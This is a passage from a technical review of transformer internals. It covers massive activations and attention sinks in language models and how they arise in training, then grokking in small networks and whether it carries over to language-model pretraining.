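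The feed-forward block can produce such values because it multiplies two functions of the same input. Consider one hidden unit whose Gate and Up weights both point along a unit direction s, with strengths a and b. Ignoring the activation function, Gate gives a(s·h) and Up gives b(s·h). Down multiplies their product by a weight c, so the unit's output is

abc(s·h)²

Normalisation has already given h a length of √d, so (s·h)² equals d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. At d = 4,096, a token that points exactly along s produces 4,096abc, while a randomly oriented token produces abc on average.

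In Llama 2 7B, all the coordinates with massive activations respond to nearly the same direction s, so they grow together in almost fixed proportions. Super weights also fit this mechanism. Sun and colleagues found abnormally large entries in Down (the c in the formula) together with closely aligned rows of Gate and Up, consistent with Yu and colleagues' earlier report.

The first token reaches the direction s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can shape that map. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

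The formula leaves out SiLU, the smooth variant of ReLU in these blocks. Sun and colleagues justified this by showing that SiLU hardly changes its input at the relevant tokens of Llama 2 7B. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, repeated the check on six models and found that the approximation held only in Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 in that model but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

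Mao and colleagues propose a version that keeps SiLU. If one coordinate of the block's input has a value x of large magnitude, the output approaches x²y*, where y* depends only on the weights. SiLU removes the hidden units whose Gate weight has the opposite sign from x, so the sign of x matters. In three of the six models, x has to be strongly negative.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the controlling coordinate is 894. Its value was 8.8 at the first token of a random sequence, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. Mao and colleagues also fed random vectors into the block, and massive activations appeared when the largest value was in coordinate 894 but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. The quadratic growth therefore does not depend on the assumption about SiLU. They do not explain why training selects a particular coordinate.

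### From a massive activation to a sink

The normalisation before each attention block turns the affected tokens into almost identical vectors. For example, RMSNorm turns both (2000, 1000, 3, −1) and (2000, 1000, −2, 4) into about (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0), leaving almost no difference in their last two coordinates.

Because identical inputs give identical keys, a head can learn queries that match this one key and send its attention there by default, regardless of the text. Sun and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens.

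The order of events across the layers is consistent with this. Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the layer right after the one that creates the massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2 and one layer before them in Pythia, but no earlier than sinks in Llama.

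Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They overwrote only coordinate 894 of the first token. When they set it to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. That may not be much of a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second can attend only to itself and the first, so even uniform attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.

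### Training models with one pattern but not the other

Intervening on a trained model can show what that model relies on, but not whether a model could learn to form sinks another way. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time.

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
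| Standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only on tokens after the first 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Constant gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
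| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The three changes to normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations, but sinks stayed about as common or became more common. With Dynamic Tanh, the model still used the first token as a fixed reference point but marked it in some other way. When the model was trained only on tokens with a long context, sinks became rare and the largest activation grew tenfold. Either pattern can therefore occur without the other. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these runs.

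Sun and colleagues conclude that very large activations and attention sinks usually occur together as a by-product of the standard design, in which each block normalises its input but not its output. A block can then add values of any size to the stream, and the next normalisation turns them into a useful fixed vector. Feed-forward blocks normally amplify these values, but they aren't essential. When the team replaced them all with extra attention blocks, the largest activation still reached 637, building up gradually over several layers, and 73.9% of heads had a sink.

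The gate results suggest that a sink gives a head a harmless place to put its attention when no token is relevant. A gate that depends on the current input can switch the head off directly, and most sinks disappeared with such a gate. A constant gate, which cannot respond to the text, made little difference.

Other experiments with gates are less consistent. In a small pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the sink fell by 17%, which was within the variation between seeds. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating reduced both patterns in Pythia-410M, with the largest layer-wise activation falling from 643 to 157. The gate's position probably matters. In an earlier experiment cited by the pilot study, a gate on the values cut the largest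 activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

Sun and colleagues give one figure per setting, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the tenfold changes.

### Rival accounts and what they predict

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training produces these patterns. Some concern massive activations and others concern sinks, so not all of them compete.

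Mingjie Sun and colleagues think massive activations act as a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of its input. If so, a model with explicit learnable biases in its attention should not need them. They added such biases, and massive activations did not form. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a related idea by giving the model a separate channel for intermediate work, but massive activations remained in the main channel. This is only weak evidence against the bias account, because a separate channel is not a bias inside attention.

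Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as protection against over-mixing, in which tokens could become too similar after many layers of attention. A head that attends to the first token adds little and so limits the mixing. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) presents this as a reason sinks are useful. This suggests that sinks should be more valuable in long contexts, which have more tokens to mix. But Sun and colleagues trained models only on long contexts and found that sinks became rare. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text.

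The third account reverses the usual direction of cause. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks lead to massive activations during training. Attention weights carry gradients backwards as well as values forwards. If token t gives a share a_ts of its attention to token s, the gradient for the value of s is

Σ a_ts g_t, summed over all tokens t from s onwards

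where g_t is the gradient arriving at token t's output from that head. If 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token and their gradients agree, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of one of them. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao examined, gradients at the first token were typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

A massive activation reduces this pressure. RMSNorm scales the gradients that pass back through it by 1/rms, where rms is the root-mean-square size of the token's vector. If a token's rms is 40 times larger, its gradients are about 40 times smaller.

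If this account is right, weakening the gradients should shrink massive activations and leave the sinks intact. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by r/(r + C), where r is its squared length and C is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale damps them most strongly. V-scale also changes the forward pass, so they trained a control that applied it only in the backward pass. In models with 0.3 billion weights, both versions greatly reduced massive activations but kept substantial sinks. With V-scale, the gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the early-token average to 5.6 times.

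The backward-only control is good evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations. However, Sun and colleagues' long-context run is difficult to explain this way, because fewer sinks should have meant less gradient pressure and smaller activations. One possibility is that the remaining sinks received a lot of attention, which a count of heads would not show. Measuring the gradients in such a model would help test this.

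The gradient account is compatible with the experiments of Mao and colleagues. Massive activations help create the sink within one pass through a trained model, and the sink may in turn encourage larger activations over thousands of training steps.

### The life cycle during training

None of these accounts explains what stops massive activations from growing. In October 2026, McClendon and colleagues studied this question in three of their own models, the smallest with 51 million weights, and in the public Pythia checkpoints. In the smallest model, the largest activation rises and then declines.

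To test whether weight decay causes the turn, the team resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, with the same batches and a constant learning rate. The median size of the activations kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it. When the learning rate also decreased on its usual schedule, the median fell by 18%. This is a clean causal test, but only for the median. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

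They then trained with decay coefficients λ between 0.05 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the largest activation peak earlier, at a height roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so four times the weight decay gives half the peak. A simple balance produces this exponent. Suppose the optimiser pushes an activation of size m upwards with strength k/m, while weight decay pulls it down with strength λm. Growth stops when

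k/m = λm, so m = √(k/λ)

McClendon and colleagues chose the form k/m to match the measured exponent, so the exponent does not confirm the model. But the same form also implies that m grows as the square root of time until weight decay matters, and the weights that produce the activation did grow this way.

The balance explains why the largest activation peaked, but not why it then declined. During the decline, the size of the weights that write the activation rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation produced per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and the team does not know why.

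Earlier work tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median, but this ratio can hide the decline in the largest activation. If the largest activation falls from 100 to 80 while the median falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio doubles from 200 to 400. In one layer of the 51-million-weight model, the ratio kept rising to about 400 even though the largest activation had peaked around step 20,000.

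Different seeds produce massive activations in different coordinates. In one Pythia-410M run, the three coordinates with the largest activations were 357, 130 and 966, and two other seeds shared none of them. These three were already the largest in the first run by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The coordinate numbers therefore have no meaning of their own, and a finding about "coordinate 894" applies to one trained model.

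### Magnitude-matched controls

At first, McClendon and colleagues thought training regulated the largest activation in a special way. When they zeroed the weights that write it and resumed training, it grew back. When they doubled it during the decline, training brought it back down. A random coordinate with equally large weights responded less strongly.

But the random coordinate also had much smaller activations, so the comparison could not separate the effect of which coordinate was changed from the effect of its size. The team therefore ran a magnitude-matched control, a null model that matches the size of the item that seems special. In one run they doubled only the largest activation. In another they scaled up the 16 largest together until the token's rms had risen by the same amount. The first change distorted the direction of the token's vector 11 times as much, yet training removed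 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other. The response depended on the total size of the vector rather than on the largest coordinate in particular.

The same mistake is easy to make when studying the most extreme member of any group. McClendon and colleagues recommend fitting the trend to members well below the top and checking whether the extreme one departs from it, because including the runners-up can pull the trend down and make the largest look exceptional. They also require at least 10 coordinates per group, because they twice saw clear differences in smaller samples disappear when they collected more.

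A related test checks whether the gradient multiplied by the token's rms stays constant when a coordinate is removed, as the gradient account implies. The product was 0.94 after removing the largest activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 after removing others. This shows that the largest coordinate behaves like the others, but it is hardly a test of the 1/rms law, because removing the largest activation changed the rms by only about 5%, which is no more than the spread of the results.

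Matched controls also need other coordinates of similar size, and fully trained models may have none. In the fully trained Pythia-410M, three coordinates account for 99% of the first token's squared length. The team ran its matched comparisons only on the 51-million-weight model, where sizes still form a continuous range, so outlier coordinates in large, fully trained models may still be specially regulated. It is also unknown why some large coordinates survive while others fade. Adam's rescaling keeps the group as a whole from decaying, but it gave similar support to the coordinates that survived and those that faded.

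### How widespread the patterns are

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 checkpoints from eight model families on the same 5,000 texts. They report that 20 of the checkpoints had massive activations, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues define them. That count may be slightly too high, because the medians given for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B imply maximum-to-median ratios of only about 59 and 742.

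The maximum value was 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B but only in the hundreds or low thousands in Qwen3.5. Within a family, larger models usually had larger maxima. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, had maxima 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, although only two pairs were compared. A fixed threshold can also be misleading. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a maximum of 7,968 but doesn't meet the definition because its median is also high.

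The life cycle in Llama 2 7B also doesn't hold for every model. Chen, Tian and colleagues found a sudden rise followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a gradual build-up through the layers in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

Hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with linear attention, give a more informative test. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that activations peak just before each full attention layer. In ten models with one full attention layer in twelve, the peak was there in at least 99.4% of cases. When the team trained new models with the full attention layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it. The pattern also appeared in 12 public hybrid models with up to 397 billion weights.

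The position of the peaks strongly suggests that massive activations are related to full attention. It does not show whether they form a sink or damp gradients, because either function would require them at the normalisation step just before attention.

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported similar patterns in image transformers and proposed adding extra tokens called registers. Vision-language versions of Qwen2.5 also have massive activations, though somewhat smaller than those of the text-only models.

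### Remedies

Engineers can work around the outliers in a finished model or train a model that has fewer of them. For finished models, Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier dimensions in higher precision and used 8-bit numbers for the rest. SmoothQuant shifts some of the rounding difficulty from the activations to the weights. For example, dividing a coordinate by 10 and multiplying the weights applied to it by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the activations easier to round.

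Other methods rotate the vector before rounding and adjust the weights to compensate. A suitable rotation spreads a single value of 60 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, adding only 60/√4096 ≈ 0.94 to the size of each. If the other values were around 0.2, the largest value after rotation would be below 2, and the rounding step would fall from 0.47 to less than 0.016.

Giving each token its own rounding scale also helps, because massive activations affect only a few tokens. Chen, Lin and Yao compared separate scales with a single fixed scale in models with 1 billion weights. The standard model performed almost as well with separate scales as at full precision, but with a fixed scale it almost completely failed to retrieve facts from texts of 2,048 tokens. The V-scale model kept much of its ability with the fixed scale. Rounding only the inputs to the Down matrices produced nearly the same contrast,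 so it makes sense to check those inputs first.

Changes to training can prevent the outliers from forming. The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose normalisation variants reduced massive activations without worsening perplexity. Qwen3.5 already uses input-dependent gates, which may partly explain its low maxima. In the hybrid models of Su and colleagues, gates on the full attention layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. The activation function can matter too. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found that squaring ReLU's output made large early-layer activations larger in a small GPT model, and that clipping them limited the damage.

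If Adam creates the preferred coordinates, training with a different optimiser should prevent them. Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to do this, and the usual outliers did not appear. Switching optimisers only for fine-tuning seems to help less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuning with Adam to fine-tuning with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. Activation outliers differed little, although the Muon models lost less accuracy from quantisation on six of eight benchmarks.

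Deleting massive activations from a trained model is risky. Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero before every full attention layer in six hybrid models. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, and accuracy on one retrieval task fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. In the two models where they deleted four random coordinates instead, performance hardly changed. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that some models tolerate suppression. A model trained with massive activations can depend on them, even though a model trained without them performs just as well.

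## Deciding whether grokking in small models applies to large ones

Explanations of grokking come from small networks that learn arithmetic, whereas researchers studied massive activations in the large models where engineers encounter them. It is unclear whether large models grok at all. The delayed learning curve, the mechanism behind it, or only the methods researchers used to find that mechanism might carry over to large models, and each possibility needs separate evidence.

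### The original experiments

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Addition modulo 97 has only 97² = 9,409 possible questions. They trained each network on a random subset of the questions and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

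In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network answered almost all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It needed nearly a million steps to do as well on questions held out of training. Smaller training sets lengthened the delay, and weight decay improved generalisation more than most other changes the team tried.

Later experiments often have much shorter delays. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with strong weight decay. In nine of ten runs it reached 99% accuracy on the training questions by step 800. All ten runs reached 99% on the test questions between steps 1,600 and 2,200. The sum of the squared weights fell from about 3,900 to about 300. The network's outputs also had Fourier structure, meaning a limited number of regular waves described them almost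 completely.

### How a network adds on a circle

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it uses the waves to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation.

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a then has the angle wa, and its vector contains the cosine and sine of that angle. Attention and the feed-forward block multiply these values to approximate

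cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final matrix gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is less than 1 for every other answer. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, one unit is 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the position of 2.

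| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for larger primes. Modulo 113, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998 at k = 1, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combined five frequencies.

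### Progress measures

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures that tracked its growth before test accuracy changed. The restricted loss uses only the parts of the output scores that belong to the five frequencies, so it is low if the circle algorithm alone is enough to answer correctly. The excluded loss is measured on the training questions with those frequencies removed, and it is low as long as memorised answers are enough.

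At first the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was memorising. For a long period after that, training and test loss hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss fell, so the network was coming to rely on the circle algorithm. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. The network had therefore been learning the algorithm for thousands of steps before the jump.

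Fourier measurements by Truong and colleagues are consistent with this account. They selected the roughly 21 frequencies that hold 99% of the output's energy in the finished networks. Before generalisation, about 12% of the energy lay outside these frequencies, compared with about 78% for a randomly memorised table. After generalisation, the figure was 0.25%, but selecting the frequencies from the finished networks more or less guaranteed a low final value. The 12% is more informative because it implies that much of the structure was present before the networks generalised.

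Computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the algorithm the network has learned by the end of training, and nobody knows that algorithm for most abilities of a language model. This limits where the method can be used more than the size of the network does.

### Rival accounts of the delay

The progress measures show what happens during the delay but not why the delay is so long. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reviews most of the proposed explanations.

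Varma and colleagues (2023) described grokking as a competition between two circuits. A memorising circuit forms quickly, but it needs larger weights for every additional example. A general circuit forms slowly, but with enough data it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. With little data, the memorising circuit is the one that needs smaller weights. This implies a critical dataset size, and they found that a grokked network lost its ability to generalise when they continued training it on a dataset below that size.

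Ziming Liu and colleagues (2022) attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. In their account, a network with large weights can fit the training data without generalising, and the delay before it generalises is the time weight decay takes to shrink them. A network that starts with small weights should generalise promptly.

Kumar and colleagues (2024) explained grokking as a transition from lazy learning to feature learning. If small weight changes have large effects on the output, a network can fit its training data while its internal features stay almost fixed. In this lazy phase, it behaves like a linear model on those features. It changes the features themselves only later. This transition does not require weight decay.

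In 2025, Prieto and colleagues pointed to a numerical failure of softmax. A network that has fitted its data can lower the loss further by scaling up its scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. With two possible answers, once the right score leads by 17, the other contributes only e⁻¹⁷ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ to the sum, so the loss rounds to zero and the right score receives no more gradient. Learning can then stall before the network generalises. Weight decay helps by keeping the scores small. A numerically safer softmax should also help, and the team used one to obtain grokking without weight decay.

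| Account | No weight decay | Larger initial weights | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Nothing favours the general solution | No direct prediction | Earlier switch; none below a critical size |
| Weight norm | No grokking if the norm starts too high | Longer delay | Matters only through the norms |
| Lazy to feature learning | Grokking still possible | Longer delay | No delay once the initial features are good enough |
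| Softmax failure | Learning may stall | Scores may grow too large sooner | Stalling should come later |

Training without weight decay is the best way to tell these accounts apart. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way. It generalised late even though its weight norm kept growing, so a shrinking norm cannot be the general explanation. Softmax failure cannot explain this case either, because the classifier was trained with squared error instead of a softmax loss. Its initial weights were eight times the usual size, a setting one would choose to produce lazy learning.

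### A law for the length of the delay

Where weight decay does drive the change, researchers should be able to calculate the delay. Truong and colleagues propose that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norm at memorisation, V_mem, and the squared norm after generalisation, V_post.

The reasoning is simple. Once the network has fitted its data, the gradient is close to zero and weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The squared norm then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ, so the fall takes about

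ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ)

steps. If this is right, multiplying the measured delay by λ and dividing it by the logarithm should always give 1/(2η), which is 500 at the team's learning rate of 0.001. The results were 625, 530, 447 and 434 for λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. That is good agreement for a formula with no fitted constant.

Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ. The measured rate was lower, only 41% above ηλ, so the gradients seem to resist the contraction slightly. The paper instead concludes that AdamW amplifies the contraction, because it uses ηλ as the basic rate.

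The formula also explains less than it appears to. V_post is known only after the network has generalised, and for any quantity that shrinks at a constant proportional rate, the time between two values follows from their ratio. It is still unknown why the network generalises at that particular norm. The team also made real forecasts at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds.

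The law does badly in two of the tests. It predicts that lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 will make grokking take ten times as long, but it took 57 times as long (100,350 steps instead of 1,760). A straight-line fit to these data still has an R² of 0.92, mainly because the slowest runs dominate it. In the other test, the delay for multiplication modulo 97 was 3.5 times that for addition. The law predicts only a small difference, because the logarithm was only about 20% larger for multiplication and the norm shrank slightly faster.

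The range of weight decay (λ) also needs care. None of the 20 runs with λ = 0.01 or less grokked, which the team attributes to the lack of a norm gap. But these runs lasted 15,000 steps and may have been too short, since for a typical norm ratio the formula implies a delay of about 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01. Only three of ten networks grokked at λ = 2 and none at λ = 5, because the strong decay kept them from reaching a high-norm memorised state.

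### Delays in models simple enough to solve

Two other 2026 papers show how little a model needs to generalise late. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier, which classifies x by the sign of w·x + b. It has no hidden layers and no features to learn, and it is trained without weight decay.

The decision boundary of a linear classifier with weights w and bias b lies at a distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin. In this setting the best boundary passes through the origin, so the distance should be zero. Late in training, only the examples closest to the boundary still affect the weights. If one class has more of these examples, they push b away from zero, and test accuracy can fall for a while. It recovers because the weight norm ‖w‖ keeps growing during this delay, but the norm grows only in proportion to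 the logarithm of the number of steps. If b stays constant, halving the distance requires doubling that logarithm, for instance by going from 1,000 steps to a million.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, constructed a slightly richer model in October. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, a core feature εy, and d features of pure noise, z. The core feature always reveals the label, but only faintly when ε is small. The prediction is

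f = θy + w·z, with θ = εuv

where training adjusts u, v and w. Ideally θ is 1 and w is zero. In a finite sample, however, the noise happens to correlate with the labels, and the model quickly uses it to fit the training data. Meanwhile θ grows slowly, since its growth rate is proportional both to ε and to θ itself. Test accuracy depends on θ/‖w‖ and therefore rises late.

Let q be the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. Without weight decay, and with u and v starting equal, the time for θ to grow from θ₀ to δ is roughly

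(1/(2εq)) · ln[δ(1 − θ₀) / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1, and 95% test accuracy requires θ ≈ 0.83. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,100 units of training time from θ₀ = 0.01 and 5,400 from θ₀ = 0.0001. Starting from a smaller θ₀ lengthens this delay, whereas in the weight-norm account smaller initial weights shorten it. An experiment on initial weights can therefore show either effect, depending on which weights the researcher scales.

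Weight decay lowers the final value of θ to 1 − λ/(εq), or to zero if this is negative. In the same example, θ ends at 0.9 when λ = 0.0001, which is enough for the model to generalise. When λ = 0.001, θ ends at zero and the model never generalises. So this model can grok without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents grokking. Gning and Dohmatob point out that their model is given the core feature from the start, while a real network has to discover it.

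Delayed generalisation evidently has several possible causes, so if a large model showed the same training and test curves, we could not tell from the curves alone which cause was responsible.

### Which model sizes grok

To study how network size affects grokking, Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo ten different primes, with ten seeds for each combination of width and prime. They looked for the smallest network that generalised late in all ten runs.

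Networks well above the estimated minimum size for memorising their training set still generalised without any delay, though one might expect the delay to begin at that size. Song and Ye fitted their networks to random labels and estimated that they store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,300 bits, so memorising it should take about 55,000 weights.

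Grokking depended on whether the network learned the memorising or the general solution faster. For each network size, Song and Ye measured how long it took to fit the same number of examples with random labels, and how long it took to generalise on the real task. Small networks memorise slowly and find the general solution first. As networks grow, the memorising time falls more steeply than the generalising time, and beyond some size it is shorter. Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller. This gap varied with the training settings, and the tests with other depths and initial weights were inconclusive.

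Larger primes mean larger tables. Song and Ye fitted curves to the two times and extrapolated them to predict that no network of any size should grok consistently beyond p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). They then trained on larger primes. The estimated limit proved too low, but the predicted trend held, with five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199.

The fitted curves are specific to this task, so nobody can use them to predict grokking in a language model from its size. But they show that more weights make grokking more likely and more data make it less likely, so grokking need not become more common as both increase.

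Other changes can shorten the delay without altering the model's size. Song and Ye report that when Pearce and colleagues (2023) gave a network a fixed circular arrangement of the numbers, it generalised immediately. In that case, most of the delay must have come from learning the arrangement.

### Grammar in small language models

Pretraining differs from all these experiments. A language model usually sees a text once or a few times, so it has little opportunity to fit its training data long before it generalises. An ability such as grammar also has no natural division into training and test questions.

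Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues made such a division in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (June 2026). They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

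For each pair, the team extracted the shortest phrase that contains the error and the context needed to recognise it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, the pair went into the exposed group; otherwise, it went into the unexposed group. The lag is the number of steps between the point where the exposed group reached 80% accuracy and the point where the unexposed group did.

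In the 60-million-weight model, the exposed group was first in five types of grammatical construction, by 100 to 900 steps out of 2,000. When the team divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, 1,000 times for each seed, lags as long as the observed ones were rare. The difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect sentences mostly rose over the same period, so the accuracy metric was not creating the effect by itself. In one attention head, the share of attention from the noun back to "this" increased by 0.81, which resembles the sparse attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found behind sudden gains in Pythia.

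The team kept only six of BLiMP's 67 types and excluded the rest because the models learned them too early or too late, or because a short phrase could not capture the error. One of the six showed no lag, and the team left it out of the main analysis after the lag test, so the fair count is five out of six types with a lag.

The random groups control for size but not for word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. The definition of exposure makes this explanation more likely, because a pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears at any point in the 2,000 steps, even at step 1,900, long after the model had mastered the pair. Matching the two groups for word frequency would be a better control, and deleting selected phrases from the training text and training again would be better still.

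Muckatira and colleagues' result is better described as a lag between familiar and unfamiliar phrases than as grokking in the usual sense. The models had not fitted their training data, since the loss was still falling and ended at 4.00, a perplexity of about 55. Performance on the two groups of phrases improved during overlapping periods, without a long plateau in between. Muckatira and colleagues call the lag an analogue of grokking and acknowledge that the unexposed pairs do not involve unseen grammar.

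The comparison between sizes is also hard to interpret. The 35-million-weight model usually reached 80% on the unexposed group earlier than the 130-million-weight model. The team suggests that the smaller model's limited capacity forces it to generalise sooner, but its learning rate was also twice as high.

Muckatira and colleagues discuss two other attempts to find grokking in pretraining. Ziyue Li and colleagues (2026) studied large mixture-of-experts models but fine-tuned them before testing, so the effect may not come from pretraining alone. Lv and colleagues (2025) reported that the ability to copy text emerges in a way that resembles grokking. Neither study used separate groups of exposed and unexposed examples. In terms of the five stages, researchers have controlled grokking by intervention in small networks and derived it for a few simple models, but they have not yet established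 that it occurs in language-model pretraining.

### Breakthroughs hidden in smooth loss curves

Large models could still learn abruptly without grokking, and the training loss might not show it. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each in a single step, at times spread evenly over training. If each skill removes a thousandth of the total loss, the loss curve looks like a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such events by splitting the loss up in two ways. They follow every example separately, and they divide each change in its loss among several directions in the space of weights. If the weights move by Δw, the part of the change that belongs to direction b is approximately

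(b·∇L)(b·Δw)

plus a correction for curvature. For example, let the gradient be (−2, 1) and the step (0.1, 0.1). The first direction lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1. The team uses directions in which the loss curves most strongly at successive checkpoints, then groups examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

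In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit but not the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. Grouping the split curves recovered both. The team also reports interpretable groups in English text.

On its own, a breakthrough as they define it is weak evidence of a jump. It is the moment when a curve accelerates most, and every curve has one, including a smooth curve with some noise. The stronger evidence is that examples grouped only by the timing of their breakthroughs turn out to need the same skill. Random directions would be a useful null model here.

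This approach needs no prior knowledge of the algorithm, so it may be easier to apply to large models than restricted and excluded loss. But it does not detect grokking, because a model can acquire a skill suddenly without a period of memorisation beforehand.

### Anti-grokking

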